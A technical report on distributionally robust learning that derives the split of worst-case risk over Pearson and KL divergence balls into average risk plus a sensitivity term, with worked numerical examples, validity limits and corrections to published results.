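# Worst-case risk over an f-divergence ball: splitting it into average risk and sensitivity, and choosing the radius

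## Average risk, worst-case risk and the f-divergence ball

Distributionally robust learning trains a statistical model to perform acceptably across a set of possible data distributions, not only the one that produced the training data. The modeller chooses a measure of distance between distributions and a radius, then looks for the model with the smallest worst-case expected loss over all distributions within that radius of the training distribution. The method belongs to a wider field, distributionally robust optimisation. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, date the field to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of how much stock a newsvendor should order when he knows only the mean and variance of demand. In machine learning, the radius matters most in practice because it governs how much accuracy on the training distribution the modeller gives up for protection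 against other distributions.

### Loss, average risk and a change of mix

A loss ℓ(θ; x, y) is a number that records how badly a model with parameters θ does on an input x whose correct answer is y. For a classifier the loss that people finally care about is usually the 0-1 loss, which equals 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Optimisation methods cope badly with a function that jumps, so practitioners train with a smooth surrogate loss such as cross-entropy and count the errors afterwards. The average risk is the expected loss on the training distribution p:

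R(θ) = E_p[ℓ(θ; x, y)]

The distribution p is unknown, so empirical risk minimisation, the default in supervised learning, replaces the expectation with the mean loss over n training examples and picks the θ that minimises this mean, often with a penalty to discourage overfitting. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, point out that this procedure assumes that the test data also come from p.

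Distribution shift occurs when that assumption fails and the test data come from some other distribution q. Speech recognition is an everyday example. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, mention that it performs well on average but is inaccurate for people with minority accents. Suppose, with invented figures, that a classifier of spoken commands learns from recordings of which 80% have a common accent and 20% a rarer one, and that it mislabels 5% of the first kind and 30% of the second. Its average risk under the 0-1 loss is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.10. If the manufacturer then sells the device in a region where half the customers have the rarer accent, the error rate rises to 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.175, although neither the classifier nor the way people with each accent speak has changed.

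Each accent in this example is a group, meaning a category whose share of the data may change at test time while the distribution within it stays the same. Hu and colleagues give a medical example in which the label "flu" covers types A, B and C, whose proportions may differ between training and use. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, list other forms of shift, including changes in the inputs, in the labels and in the environment over time. They cite medical imaging and the perception systems of self-driving cars among the areas where performance has suffered.

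A manufacturer who knew the new mix of accents in advance could give the rarer recordings more weight in training. Distributionally robust learning addresses the harder problem of preparing for a q that is unknown at training time.

### Measuring the distance from p to q

Some rule has to say which distributions q deserve protection. An f-divergence supplies one by looking at the ratio q/p, which says how much more common each kind of example is under q than under p:

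D_f(q‖p) = E_p[f(q/p)], where f is convex and f(1) = 0

If q equals p, the ratio q/p is 1 everywhere and the divergence is zero. By Jensen's inequality, the average of f(q/p) under p is at least f of the average ratio. The average ratio is 1 and f(1) = 0, so the divergence is never negative.

This report mainly uses two choices of f. The Pearson divergence has f(t) = (t − 1)², so D_f(q‖p) is the variance of q/p under p, because that ratio has mean 1. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence has f(t) = t log t, so it is the average of log(q/p) under q. Kuhn and colleagues, among others, write the KL function as t log t − t + 1, which gives the same divergence because the extra terms average to zero under p.

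In the speech example, the ratio is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for the common accent and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for the rarer one. The Pearson divergence of the new region from the training data is therefore 0.8 × (0.375)² + 0.2 × (1.5)² = 0.5625, while the KL divergence is about 0.22. A radius can therefore be interpreted only when f is specified.

The ambiguity set contains every q with D_f(q‖p) ≤ δ, where δ is the radius. A Pearson ball of radius 0.6 around the training distribution contains the half-and-half region, but one of radius 0.5 does not. "Ball" is a slightly loose term, because neither divergence is symmetric in its two arguments. The training distribution is always the second argument, the reference.

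### The adversary as a set of weights

Choosing a distribution q in the ball around p is equivalent to choosing weights w = q/p on the existing data, subject to three conditions. The weights must be non-negative, E_p[w] must equal 1 so that q has total probability 1, and E_p[f(w)], which is the divergence, must be at most δ. Any w that meets these conditions defines a distribution q = wp in the ball. The expected loss under q is then a weighted expected loss under p, E_q[ℓ] = E_p[wℓ].

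The worst-case risk is the largest expected loss that any such choice can produce:

R_δ(θ) = max E_q[ℓ(θ; x, y)] over all q with D_f(q‖p) ≤ δ

= max E_p[w ℓ(θ; x, y)] over all w ≥ 0 with E_p[w] = 1 and E_p[f(w)] ≤ δ

(strictly a supremum, since the maximum need not be attained). Distributionally robust learning then solves

min over θ of R_δ(θ)

The literature usually describes this min-max problem as a game in which the learner picks θ and an adversary, which stands for the inner maximisation, replies with the worst q. With n training examples, the adversary chooses a weight w_i for each example, subject to the weights having mean 1 and the values f(w_i) having mean at most δ. The learner minimises the weighted mean loss (1/n) Σ w_i ℓ_i(θ). Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, describe a training method that finds the worst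 weights at the current θ, then takes a gradient descent step on the weighted loss, and repeats. Examples with losses above the mean gain weight and the others lose it.

For the speech classifier under the 0-1 loss, a Pearson radius of 0.25 lets the adversary put weight 2.5 on every misclassified recording and 5/6 on every correct one. The mean weight is 0.1 × 2.5 + 0.9 × 5/6 = 1, the mean of (w − 1)² is exactly 0.25, and the error rate rises from 0.10 to 0.25, the worst this radius allows. An adversary who could change only the mix of accents could raise the rarer accent's share to at most 40% and the error rate to 0.15. The full ball therefore allows much more than a change in the mix of accents. It also covers changes in how labels relate to inputs, because the weights attach to pairs (x, y), so Duchi and Namkoong call the approach more conservative than most methods that adapt a model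 to a known target.

For the Pearson and KL divergences, a radius of zero leaves only p in the ball, so R_0(θ) = R(θ). The worst-case risk never decreases as δ grows. If the loss is convex in θ, the worst-case risk is convex too, because it is a maximum of convex functions, so the optimisation remains feasible. If the test distribution lies in the ball, R_δ(θ) is an upper bound on the expected loss under that distribution. However, Duchi and Namkoong concede that for a shift that is not the worst case, the formulation does not in itself guarantee better results than empirical risk minimisation.

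Every q in the ball is a reweighting of p, so an event with probability zero under p also has probability zero under q (Aigner-Horev, Rosenberg and Weiss, 2026, *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences*). If an accent is absent from the training distribution, no distribution in the ball includes it, whatever the radius. Wasserstein balls, which measure distance by how much probability must move and how far, can include such new inputs, but the resulting problems are usually harder to solve.

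### Sampling error and a change of population

Researchers use these balls for two different reasons, and the formulas look so similar that it is easy to wrongly apply a conclusion from one setting to the other.

One reason is sampling error. Even if the test data come from p, the modeller has only n examples, and a model can do well on them by luck. A ball around the sample guards against chance differences between sample and population, which shrink as n grows. When the data fall into a fixed number of categories, n times the divergence between the true and observed frequencies approaches a chi-squared distribution that does not depend on n, so the radius needed for a given level of confidence falls like 1/n. For general data, *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives* (Duchi and Namkoong, 2016) uses a radius of ρ/n, where the constant ρ sets the confidence level. Its ball contains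 only distributions supported on the sample points, so it cannot contain a continuous p, but the paper uses the ball to bound the average risk, which does not require p to be inside.

The other reason is that the population may change between training and use, which more data cannot prevent. A million recordings from the original market describe that market precisely but don't capture the accents of the next one. To guard against such a change, the radius must stay fixed as n grows. Hu and colleagues explain in a footnote that work with a decaying radius treats the average risk as the true objective, whereas they keep the same δ > 0 for the sample and the population. Duchi and Namkoong, in their paper on fixed radii, likewise say that the size of the radius depends on which of the two goals the modeller has.

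With a Pearson radius of 10/n, a sample of 1,000 recordings gives δ = 0.01, which lets the share of the rarer accent rise from 20% to 24%. With 100,000 recordings, the limit is 20.4%. Protection against a market where both accents have equal shares requires δ = 0.5625, whatever the sample size. Li and colleagues, whose own bounds concern Wasserstein balls, likewise complain that much of the theory requires a vanishing radius, which makes the method a remedy for overfitting and gives little insight into shifts of appreciable size.

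Neither kind of ball is meant for corrupted training data. Blanchet and colleagues assign that problem to classical robust statistics, which tries to undo errors that entered the data before fitting. The two approaches can conflict, since robust statistics would reduce the influence of a mislabelled example with a huge loss, while the adversary would increase it.

### Origins and notation

Bagnell (2005), in *Robust Supervised Learning*, brought bounded changes of the test distribution into supervised learning, with an algorithm that wraps around existing training methods. Ben-Tal, den Hertog and colleagues (2013), in *Robust solutions of optimization problems affected by uncertain probabilities*, studied f-divergence balls in operations research, where inventory and investment problems depend on probabilities estimated from past data. They justified the balls as confidence sets and showed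 that the robust version of a linear problem remains tractable for most of the usual choices of f. Duchi and Namkoong (shorter version published as Namkoong and Duchi, NIPS 2017) related the shrinking ball to a penalty on the variance of the loss. Hu and colleagues (2018) applied the fixed ball to classification, found that it could fail to produce robust classifiers, and proposed letting the adversary change only the shares of groups. For that restricted problem, they split the worst-case risk into average risk plus √δ times a sensitivity term.

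These literatures grew up partly apart and do not share a vocabulary.

| Symbol or term | Meaning | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| p, q | training distribution; possible test distribution | P and Q, or P₀ and Q |
| w = q/p | weight on an example | density ratio r; likelihood ratio L |
| f | convex function with f(1) = 0 | φ, entropy function |
| δ | radius: the largest divergence from p allowed | ρ, r |
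| ambiguity set | all q with D_f(q‖p) ≤ δ | uncertainty set, uncertainty region |
| R(θ) | average risk | ordinary risk, population risk |
| R_δ(θ) | worst-case risk | adversarial risk, robust risk |
| Pearson divergence | f(t) = (t − 1)² | chi-square; modified chi-square |

The label "modified chi-square" comes from the preprint of the Ben-Tal paper (Ben-Tal, den Hertog and colleagues, 2011), where "chi-square" alone refers to a different divergence, with f(t) = (t − 1)²/t.

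One difference changes the numbers as well as the names. Several papers, including both by Duchi and Namkoong, define the chi-square divergence with f(t) = (t − 1)²/2. If the radius in such a paper is ρ/n, its constraint reads ½ E[(w − 1)²] ≤ ρ/n, which is the same as E[(w − 1)²] ≤ 2ρ/n. The conversion to the Pearson radius is therefore

δ = 2ρ/n

or δ = 2ρ where the paper holds its radius fixed at ρ. A published radius of 0.5 under the halved definition corresponds to δ = 1.

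## How the worst-case risk splits into average risk and sensitivity

Computing a worst-case risk from its definition means searching over every distribution in the ball. For the Pearson divergence this search has a closed-form answer, provided that the radius is not too large:

R_δ(θ) = R(θ) + √δ · σ(θ)

Here σ(θ) is the standard deviation of the loss under p. The speech classifier above has R = 0.10, and its 0-1 loss has a standard deviation of √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.3. At δ = 0.25 the formula gives 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.25, the same worst case as before. If only the mix of accents can change, σ becomes the standard deviation of the two accents' error rates. This σ is 0.1, so the formula gives 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.15, which also matches the earlier result.

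### Deriving the formula

Fix θ and write ℓ for the loss, R for its mean and σ² for its variance. The adversary chooses weights w ≥ 0 with E_p[w] = 1 and E_p[(w − 1)²] ≤ δ. Subtracting the average risk from the reweighted risk leaves the increase that the adversary causes:

E_p[wℓ] − R = E_p[(w − 1)ℓ]

Because w − 1 has mean zero, subtracting the constant R from the loss does not change this expectation:

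E_p[(w − 1)ℓ] = E_p[(w − 1)(ℓ − R)]

The right-hand side is the covariance between weight and loss. The adversary therefore gains only to the extent that high weights fall on high losses. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, a covariance is at most the product of the two standard deviations:

E_p[(w − 1)(ℓ − R)] ≤ √E_p[(w − 1)²] · √E_p[(ℓ − R)²] ≤ √δ · σ

So no distribution in the ball raises the expected loss by more than √δ σ. It remains to find weights that achieve this increase. Cauchy-Schwarz holds with equality when w − 1 is a positive multiple of ℓ − R, say c(ℓ − R). The last inequality becomes an equality when the weights use up the whole radius. Since the mean square of c(ℓ − R) is c²σ², this requires c = √δ/σ, and the maximising weights are

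w* = 1 + √δ (ℓ − R)/σ

These weights have mean 1 and divergence exactly δ. If none of them is negative, they define a distribution in the ball, and the worst-case risk equals R + √δ σ. (If σ = 0, every example has the same loss, reweighting has no effect, and the worst-case risk is R.)

An example whose loss is k standard deviations above the mean gets weight 1 + k√δ. At δ = 0.25, a loss two standard deviations above the mean doubles the example's weight, and a loss one standard deviation below the mean halves it.

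The derivation also shows what happens under a distribution q that is not the worst one. A covariance is the product of two standard deviations and a correlation, so for any q with Pearson divergence D from p,

E_q[ℓ] = R + √D · σ · corr(w, ℓ)

The worst case has correlation 1. With correlation −1, the second term changes sign and the expected loss falls to R − √D σ, which is the best case at that distance if the weights stay non-negative. This reversed form arises when a modeller optimises under the most favourable distribution in the ball. *Achieving First-Order Statistical Improvements in Data-Driven Optimization* (2026) covers this form too and credits the framework to Jiang and Xie.

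### When the equality is exact

The derivation set aside one constraint, that weights cannot be negative. The smallest weight belongs to the smallest loss, m, and equals 1 − √δ (R − m)/σ. It is non-negative when

δ ≤ σ²/(R − m)²

This condition is necessary as well as sufficient, because w* is the only choice of weights that turns both inequalities above into equalities.

The losses below the mean set the limit on the radius. The adversary adds weight to bad examples by taking it from good ones, and the formula fails once this would require a negative weight on some good example. A few very large losses do not cause this problem directly, since their weights only grow. For the 0-1 loss over single examples, m = 0 and σ² = R(1 − R), so the limit is (1 − R)/R. For the speech classifier this is 9, and at that radius the adversary has moved all the weight onto the errors.

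Above the limit the formula gives too high a value, but it is still an upper bound. Kuhn and colleagues prove the bound for every radius by a different route, which also explains where the slack comes from. They attach a multiplier λ to the divergence constraint and another, λ₀, to the requirement that the weights have mean 1. This turns the adversary's maximisation into a minimisation over the two multipliers, and they bound the result by

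R_δ(θ) ≤ min over λ₀ and λ > 0 of R + λδ + E_p[(ℓ − λ₀)²]/(4λ)

The best λ₀ is R, which reduces the last term to σ²/(4λ). The best λ is then σ/(2√δ), which makes λδ and σ²/(4λ) both equal to √δ σ/2, so they sum to √δ σ. The proof gives an inequality because it replaces the exact dual function with a parabola, which keeps curving where the adversary would set a weight to zero and the exact function becomes flat. The two functions agree at every example whose weight w* is non-negative, so the condition for equality is the same as before.

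### The group version and classifier A

Hu and colleagues apply the same reasoning to an adversary who can change only the shares of groups. All examples in group z then share one weight w_z, and the reweighted risk becomes Σ p_z w_z R_z, where p_z is the group's share of the training distribution and R_z is the average risk within it. The derivation goes through with group risks in place of individual losses. The group-level worst-case risk is

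R + √δ · σ, where σ² = Σ p_z (R_z − R)²

and the weights are w*_z = 1 + √δ (R_z − R)/σ. The condition for equality also has the same form, with m now the smallest group risk. Hu and colleagues state the condition loosely, asking only that δ be "not so large", and remark that for small δ the non-negativity constraint often holds in practice. The explicit limit makes it possible to check this for a given model.

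Take an invented classifier, A, and three groups with shares 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Its error rates on them are 0.05, 0.15 and 0.40. The average risk is

R = 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.105

The group error rates differ from R by −0.055, 0.045 and 0.295. Squaring these deviations and weighting them by the shares gives

σ² = 0.7 × 0.003025 + 0.2 × 0.002025 + 0.1 × 0.087025 = 0.011225

so σ = 0.106. The third group holds a tenth of the data but accounts for 78% of this variance.

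At δ = 0.5, √δ/σ is 6.67, and the weights are

w*₁ = 1 − 6.67 × 0.055 = 0.63

w*₂ = 1 + 6.67 × 0.045 = 1.30

w*₃ = 1 + 6.67 × 0.295 = 2.97

The formula puts the worst-case risk at 0.105 + 0.707 × 0.106 = 0.180. Direct reweighting confirms it. Multiplying each share by its weight gives new shares of 0.443, 0.260 and 0.297, which add up to 1. The error rate under this mix is

0.443 × 0.05 + 0.260 × 0.15 + 0.297 × 0.40 = 0.180

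The divergence also comes out right: 0.7 × 0.367² + 0.2 × 0.300² + 0.1 × 1.969² = 0.50.

The first group has the smallest error rate, so it limits the radius to 0.011225/0.055² = 3.71. The table shows what the adversary does at radii up to this limit.

| δ | w*₁ | w*₂ | w*₃ | New share of group 3 | Worst-case risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.105 |
| 0.01 | 0.95 | 1.04 | 1.28 | 0.13 | 0.116 |
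| 0.04 | 0.90 | 1.08 | 1.56 | 0.16 | 0.126 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 1.30 | 2.97 | 0.30 | 0.180 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 1.42 | 3.78 | 0.38 | 0.211 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 1.60 | 4.94 | 0.49 | 0.255 |
| 3.71 | 0 | 1.82 | 6.36 | 0.64 | 0.309 |

At the last radius, the worst-case distribution gives no weight to the first group, which supplies 70% of the training data. A modeller who would never expect such a shift can use the formula for A without worrying about the limit.

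The middle group also gains weight throughout, although its error rate is only 0.15, because the adversary raises the weight of every group that is worse than average, in proportion to how much worse it is. Shifting weight to the middle group alone would raise the overall error rate less. For example, shares of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 give a divergence of 0.257 and an error rate of 0.125, while the worst mix at the same divergence has an error rate of 0.159. This shift produces only 37% of the largest possible increase because the correlation between its weights and the group risks is 0.37.

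The closed form saves computation in training, because the learner needs the worst weights at every gradient step. Danskin's theorem, a standard result about the derivatives of maxima, justifies holding those weights fixed while taking the gradient. For the Pearson divergence, Hu and colleagues compute the weights directly from the group risks in time proportional to the number of groups. The KL divergence requires a one-dimensional search instead. In both cases, they found the extra computation negligible compared with computing the losses and their gradients.

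### The sample version

With n training examples, the expectation under p becomes a mean over the sample. Duchi and Namkoong work with the probability that the adversary gives to each example and measure its departure from 1/n. They too centre the losses and apply Cauchy-Schwarz. In their notation, with half the Pearson divergence and a radius of ρ/n, the worst-case risk over the sample is

mean loss + √(2ρ s²/n)

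where s² is the sample variance of the losses. Under the conversion δ = 2ρ/n, the second term is √δ s. The variance here divides by n. Software that divides by n − 1 reports a slightly larger standard deviation, so the same formula with that figure overstates the penalty by a factor of √(n/(n − 1)), which matters only for very small samples.

Suppose that a model has losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 1.0 on five examples. The mean is 0.4 and the variance is 0.1. With ρ = 1, the Pearson radius is δ = 0.4 and √δ/s is exactly 2, so the weights are 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 and 2.2. The formula gives 0.4 + √(0.4 × 0.1) = 0.6. The weighted mean agrees:

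(0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 + 1.0 × 0.4 + 2.2 × 1.0)/5 = 0.6

The smallest loss lies 0.3 below the mean, so the equality holds up to δ = 0.1/0.09 = 1.11, or ρ = 2.78.

Duchi and Namkoong are interested in this term because it appears in generalisation bounds, which limit the average risk on new data using quantities computed from a sample. In a typical bound for bounded losses, the average risk is, with high probability, at most the mean training loss, plus a constant times √(variance/n), plus a remainder of order 1/n. The worst-case risk over their shrinking ball has the same form, so minimising it comes close to minimising an upper bound on the average risk.

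If all losses lie in an interval of length M, the worst-case risk falls short of mean + √δ s by at most Mδ. For M = 1, s = 0.3 and δ = 0.01, the penalty √δ s is 0.03 and the shortfall is at most 0.01. With ρ fixed, δ shrinks like 1/n as n grows, so the bound on the shortfall also shrinks like 1/n, while the penalty shrinks only like 1/√n.

The shortfall usually disappears in this setting. The mean loss exceeds the smallest loss by at most M, so equality holds whenever the variance is at least δM². With δ = 2ρ/n, this threshold goes to zero as n grows, so any bounded loss with positive variance meets it with high probability once n is large enough. Training moves through many values of θ, and the formula should hold at all of them. Duchi and Namkoong prove that it holds simultaneously for every model in a class whose loss variance exceeds a threshold that depends on ρM²/n and on the richness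 of the class.

When the radius δ is fixed to guard against a change of population, collecting more data does not ensure that the formula holds. The estimates of R and σ become more precise, but the limit on δ converges to its population value while the radius stays the same. A modeller who wants to use the formula at δ = 0.5 has to check the non-negativity condition for their model.

### Why the second term is a sensitivity

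Hu and colleagues call the two terms "ordinary risk" and "sensitivity". They chose the name "sensitivity" because the second term is large when a classifier does very badly on a few groups, so its accuracy can fall sharply if the test data concentrate in those groups. If the classifier is about equally accurate on all groups, changing the groups' shares of the data has little effect on its overall accuracy.

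The name also has a more exact justification. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2020), in *Worst-case sensitivity*, define the worst-case sensitivity of a decision as the rate at which its worst-case expected cost rises when the ambiguity set first grows from a single distribution. For the Pearson ball, this rate is

lim as δ → 0 of (R_δ(θ) − R(θ))/√δ = σ(θ)

The plot of worst-case risk against √δ is a line with intercept R and slope σ. For classifier A, the intercept is 0.105 and the slope is 0.106, and the line stays straight until √δ reaches 1.93 (δ = 3.71). The slope at zero radius therefore describes the response to quite large shifts as well as tiny ones. Other smooth f-divergences give the same slope at zero radius up to a constant factor, but their plots generally curve.

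The square root appears because the expected loss changes linearly with the size of a small reweighting, while the divergence grows quadratically. Let w = 1 + th, where h has mean zero and t is small. The expected loss changes by t E_p[hℓ], and the divergence is t² E_p[h²]. Doubling the increase in risk therefore takes four times the radius. In the table, the risk rises by 0.011 at δ = 0.01 and by 0.021 at δ = 0.04. The slope against δ is σ/(2√δ), which is infinite at zero, so the first small amount of robustness has a disproportionate effect on the objective.

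*Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Gotoh, Kim and Lim, 2025) extends the idea to a wider family of ambiguity sets. Much earlier work treated the second term as a regulariser, a penalty meant to lower the expected cost on new data. Gotoh, Kim and Lim argue that it should instead be read as a measure of robustness and an objective in its own right, so a decision-maker may reasonably accept a higher expected cost to reduce it. It makes sense to read the term as a penalty when the radius shrinks as the sample grows, and as a sensitivity when the radius is fixed.

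Gotoh and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, worst-case sensitivity behaves like a measure of spread: it is zero only if the cost is constant, it scales with the cost, and it doesn't change when a constant is added to every cost. Because of the last property, sensitivity measures only how much a change of distribution can raise the risk above its current level, so it means little without the average risk. For example, a classifier that errs 40% of the time on every group has zero sensitivity, even though it does as badly on every group as A does on its worst.

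### Why one trains on the worst-case risk

When the loss is convex in θ, the worst-case risk is too, because it is a maximum of convex functions. Maurer and Pontil had proposed essentially minimising R + √δ σ directly, with the sample mean and sample variance. But Duchi and Namkoong explain that the standard deviation of a convex loss is in general not convex in θ, so an optimiser may stop at a local minimum that is far from the best solution.

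Duchi and Namkoong illustrate the failure with the loss |θ − X|, where X takes the values −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 with equal probability. The loss is convex in θ for each X, but its standard deviation has two minima of 0.707, at θ = −0.25 and θ = 0.25, and rises to 0.748 between them at θ = 0. When θ moves beyond 2 in either direction, the standard deviation stays at 1.414, even though the loss keeps growing for every value of X.

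R + √δ σ is convex on any convex region of θ where the non-negativity condition holds throughout, because there it equals the worst-case risk, which is convex. It can be non-convex only where some weight w* would be negative. In the example, the losses at θ = 0 are 2, 1, 0, 1 and 2, with mean 1.2 and variance 0.56, so the condition holds there only up to δ = 0.56/1.44 ≈ 0.39. At δ = 1, R + √δ σ equals 1.948 at θ = 0 but 1.942 at both θ = −0.1 and θ = 0.1, so it is not convex, since a convex function cannot be higher at a midpoint than at both ends. A learner cannot tell in advance which values of θ the optimiser will visit, but the worst-case risk is convex over all of them.

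Negative weights cause a second problem besides the loss of convexity. The gradient of R + √δ σ is E_p[w* ∇ℓ], so gradient descent pushes the loss up on examples where w* is negative. These are the examples the model handles best, and raising their loss lowers the objective by narrowing the spread of losses. For classifier A at δ = 6, if the error rate on the first group rises from 0.05 to 0.06 and nothing else changes, R + √δ σ falls from 0.365 to 0.363. The true worst-case risk cannot fall this way, because its weights are never negative and a higher loss on any example can only raise it or leave it unchanged.

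Convexity matters less when the choice is among a short list of options, because the formula can be evaluated for each one. *DARC* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) aligns a language model without retraining it, by picking one of several candidate responses to a prompt in a way that accounts for disagreement about which response is good. Responses are judged by a satisfaction score, so the worst case is the lowest mean score over reweightings of the raters. The derivation above, with its sign reversed, gives mean − √δ σ. The highest score now sets the limit on the radius, because satisfied raters lose weight.

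Suppose five raters give one response scores of 5, 5, 5, 5 and 1, and all give another a 4. The first response has the higher mean, 4.2 against 4, but its standard deviation is 1.6. At δ = 0.25 its worst-case mean is 4.2 − 0.5 × 1.6 = 3.4, which is below the second response's 4. The adversary produces this mean by doubling the weight of the rater who gave a 1 and cutting each other rater's weight to three quarters of its original value. Zou and colleagues use a KL-based score as their main rule and treat the mean-minus-deviation form as a special case.

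## Where the split is only approximate: large radii and other divergences

The equality R_δ(θ) = R(θ) + √δ σ(θ) requires the Pearson divergence and a radius of at most σ²/(R − m)², where m is the smallest loss. Above that radius, the formula overstates the worst-case risk. With most other divergences, it is an approximation at every positive radius and can overstate or understate the worst-case risk.

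### Above the limit: clipped weights

Above the limit, it is not enough to replace the negative weights in w* with zeros, because the mean weight would then exceed 1. The other weights have to change too, and the best choice has the form

w = c · max(ℓ − η, 0)

where η is a threshold and c is the constant that brings the mean weight to 1. Below the limit, η equals R − σ/√δ, which is lower than every loss, and these weights are the same as w*. As δ grows, the threshold rises past the smallest losses, and examples below it get no weight.

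The exact worst-case risk follows from Cauchy-Schwarz once more. For any threshold η, E_p[wℓ] is at most η + E_p[w max(ℓ − η, 0)], and the mean of w² is at most 1 + δ, so

R_δ(θ) ≤ η + √(1 + δ) · √E_p[max(ℓ − η, 0)²]

The smallest value of the right-hand side over all η is the worst-case risk itself. Finding it takes a one-dimensional search.

For classifier A, whose three groups have shares 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and error rates 0.05, 0.15 and 0.40, the limit is 3.71. Above it the results are:

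| δ | w₁ | w₂ | w₃ | Worst-case risk | R + √δ σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.71 | 0 | 1.82 | 6.36 | 0.309 | 0.309 |
| 5 | 0 | 1.23 | 7.55 | 0.339 | 0.342 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.86 | 8.28 | 0.357 | 0.365 |
| 7 | 0 | 0.54 | 8.91 | 0.373 | 0.385 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0.400 | 0.423 |
| 16 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0.400 | 0.529 |

Once the first group's weight reaches zero, the adversary can add weight to the third group only by taking it from the second, so the second group's weight starts to fall. Beyond δ = 5.6 it is below 1, although this group is still worse than average. At δ = 9 all the weight is on the worst group, so a larger radius cannot raise the risk further. In general, putting all the weight on a group with share p requires a Pearson divergence of 1/p − 1, which is 9 for a share of one tenth.

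At δ = 6, more than 1.5 times the limit, the formula overstates the worst-case risk by only 0.008. Far above the limit, it can give impossible error rates. For the speech classifier at δ = 16, it gives 0.1 + 4 × 0.3 = 1.3, or 130%.

Radii this large occur in practice. In one experiment, Duchi and Namkoong predict whether an HIV enzyme will cut a given protein, using about 5,900 training examples and values of ρ up to 100,000. The largest ρ corresponds to a Pearson radius of about 34, where the equality holds only if the mean loss is within 0.17 standard deviations of the smallest loss. Their training method does not depend on the equality, because it computes the exact worst-case weights at each step, which takes little more computation than sorting the losses.

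### What Duchi and Namkoong's Theorem 1 guarantees

The theorem concerns a sample of n losses that lie in an interval of length M. With s for the sample standard deviation and δ = 2ρ/n for the Pearson radius, its first part reads

max(√δ s − Mδ, 0) ≤ worst-case risk − mean loss ≤ √δ s

This holds for every sample and every radius, but the lower bound is not very informative. The equality is exact when s is at least √δ M, so the lower bound is needed only when s is smaller. But then √δ s is less than Mδ, and the lower bound is zero. When clipping occurs, the bound therefore shows only that the worst-case risk is at least the mean loss. For classifier A at δ = 6, it allows the formula to be too high by as much as 0.26, while the actual error is 0.008.

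The second part gives the probability that the equality is exact. For losses between 0 and 1 with population variance σ², this probability is at least

1 − exp(−nσ²/11)

once n is at least 44/σ². That is the condition as printed, but it omits ρ. The proof in the paper's appendix relies on n ≥ 44ρ/σ², and the theorem fails without it when ρ is large. The speech classifier has σ² = 0.09, so the printed condition asks for 489 examples. With 500 examples and ρ = 5,000, the theorem as printed would promise equality with a probability of 98%. But the Pearson radius is then 20, more than twice this classifier's limit of 9, and the equality almost certainly fails. With the condition corrected, ρ = 5 requires 2,445 examples, and the probability of failure is then at most about two in a billion.

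In terms of the radius, the corrected condition is δ ≤ σ²/22. For the speech classifier this allows radii up to 0.004, although the equality holds up to 9. The gap arises because the proof has to cover every bounded loss. It allows for a mean loss as far as M above the smallest loss and a sample variance as low as 3/64 of the population variance. The theorem works well for a radius that shrinks like 1/n but is of little use for a fixed one.

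### Other smooth divergences

For a smooth f other than the Pearson one, the formula survives as the first part of an expansion for small δ:

R_δ(θ) = R(θ) + √(2δ/f''(1)) · σ(θ) + smaller terms

The second derivative f''(1) appears because it determines the cost of a small reweighting. Write w = 1 + u, where u has mean zero and is small. Near t = 1, a Taylor expansion gives

f(1 + u) ≈ f(1) + f'(1) u + f''(1) u²/2

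The first term is zero by definition, and the second averages to zero because u does. The f-divergence is therefore about f''(1)/2 times the mean of u², and the mean of u² is the Pearson divergence. So a small f-divergence ball of radius δ is nearly the same set as a Pearson ball of radius 2δ/f''(1), and the earlier derivation applies with this radius in place of δ.

The Pearson function has f''(1) = 2, so its leading term is again √δ σ. The KL function t log t has f''(1) = 1, so its leading term is √(2δ) σ, and a KL radius of 0.25 matches a Pearson radius of 0.5. The halved chi-square function in Duchi and Namkoong's papers also has f''(1) = 1, so their radius doubles when converted to a Pearson radius.

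Gotoh and colleagues prove the expansion for every strictly convex f with a continuous second derivative that is positive at 1. Their printed formula for the worst weights, 1 + √(2δ)(ℓ − R)/σ, is missing a factor of 1/√f''(1), so it is correct only when f''(1) = 1, as it is for KL. For the Pearson divergence, the formula gives weights whose divergence is twice the permitted radius.

### The KL ball in detail

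The worst weights in a KL ball grow exponentially with the loss:

w = exp(λℓ) / E_p[exp(λℓ)]

where λ takes the value that makes the divergence equal to δ. These weights are always positive, so no clipping occurs. Kuhn and colleagues derive the worst-case risk from the same two multipliers that they use for the Pearson ball. For KL, the multiplier for the mean-weight condition has an explicit solution, which leaves a minimisation over a single number. With that number written as 1/λ, the result is

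R_δ(θ) = min over λ > 0 of (δ + log E_p[exp(λℓ)])/λ

For classifier A at δ = 0.25, the solution is λ = 4.94 and the weights are 0.63, 1.03 and 3.54. The exact worst-case risk is

0.7 × 0.63 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 1.03 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.54 × 0.40 = 0.195

The leading term gives 0.180, which is also the exact value for the Pearson ball of radius 0.5. The weights for that ball are 0.63, 1.30 and 2.97. The KL and Pearson adversaries take the same amount of probability from the first group, but the KL adversary moves nearly all of it to the third.

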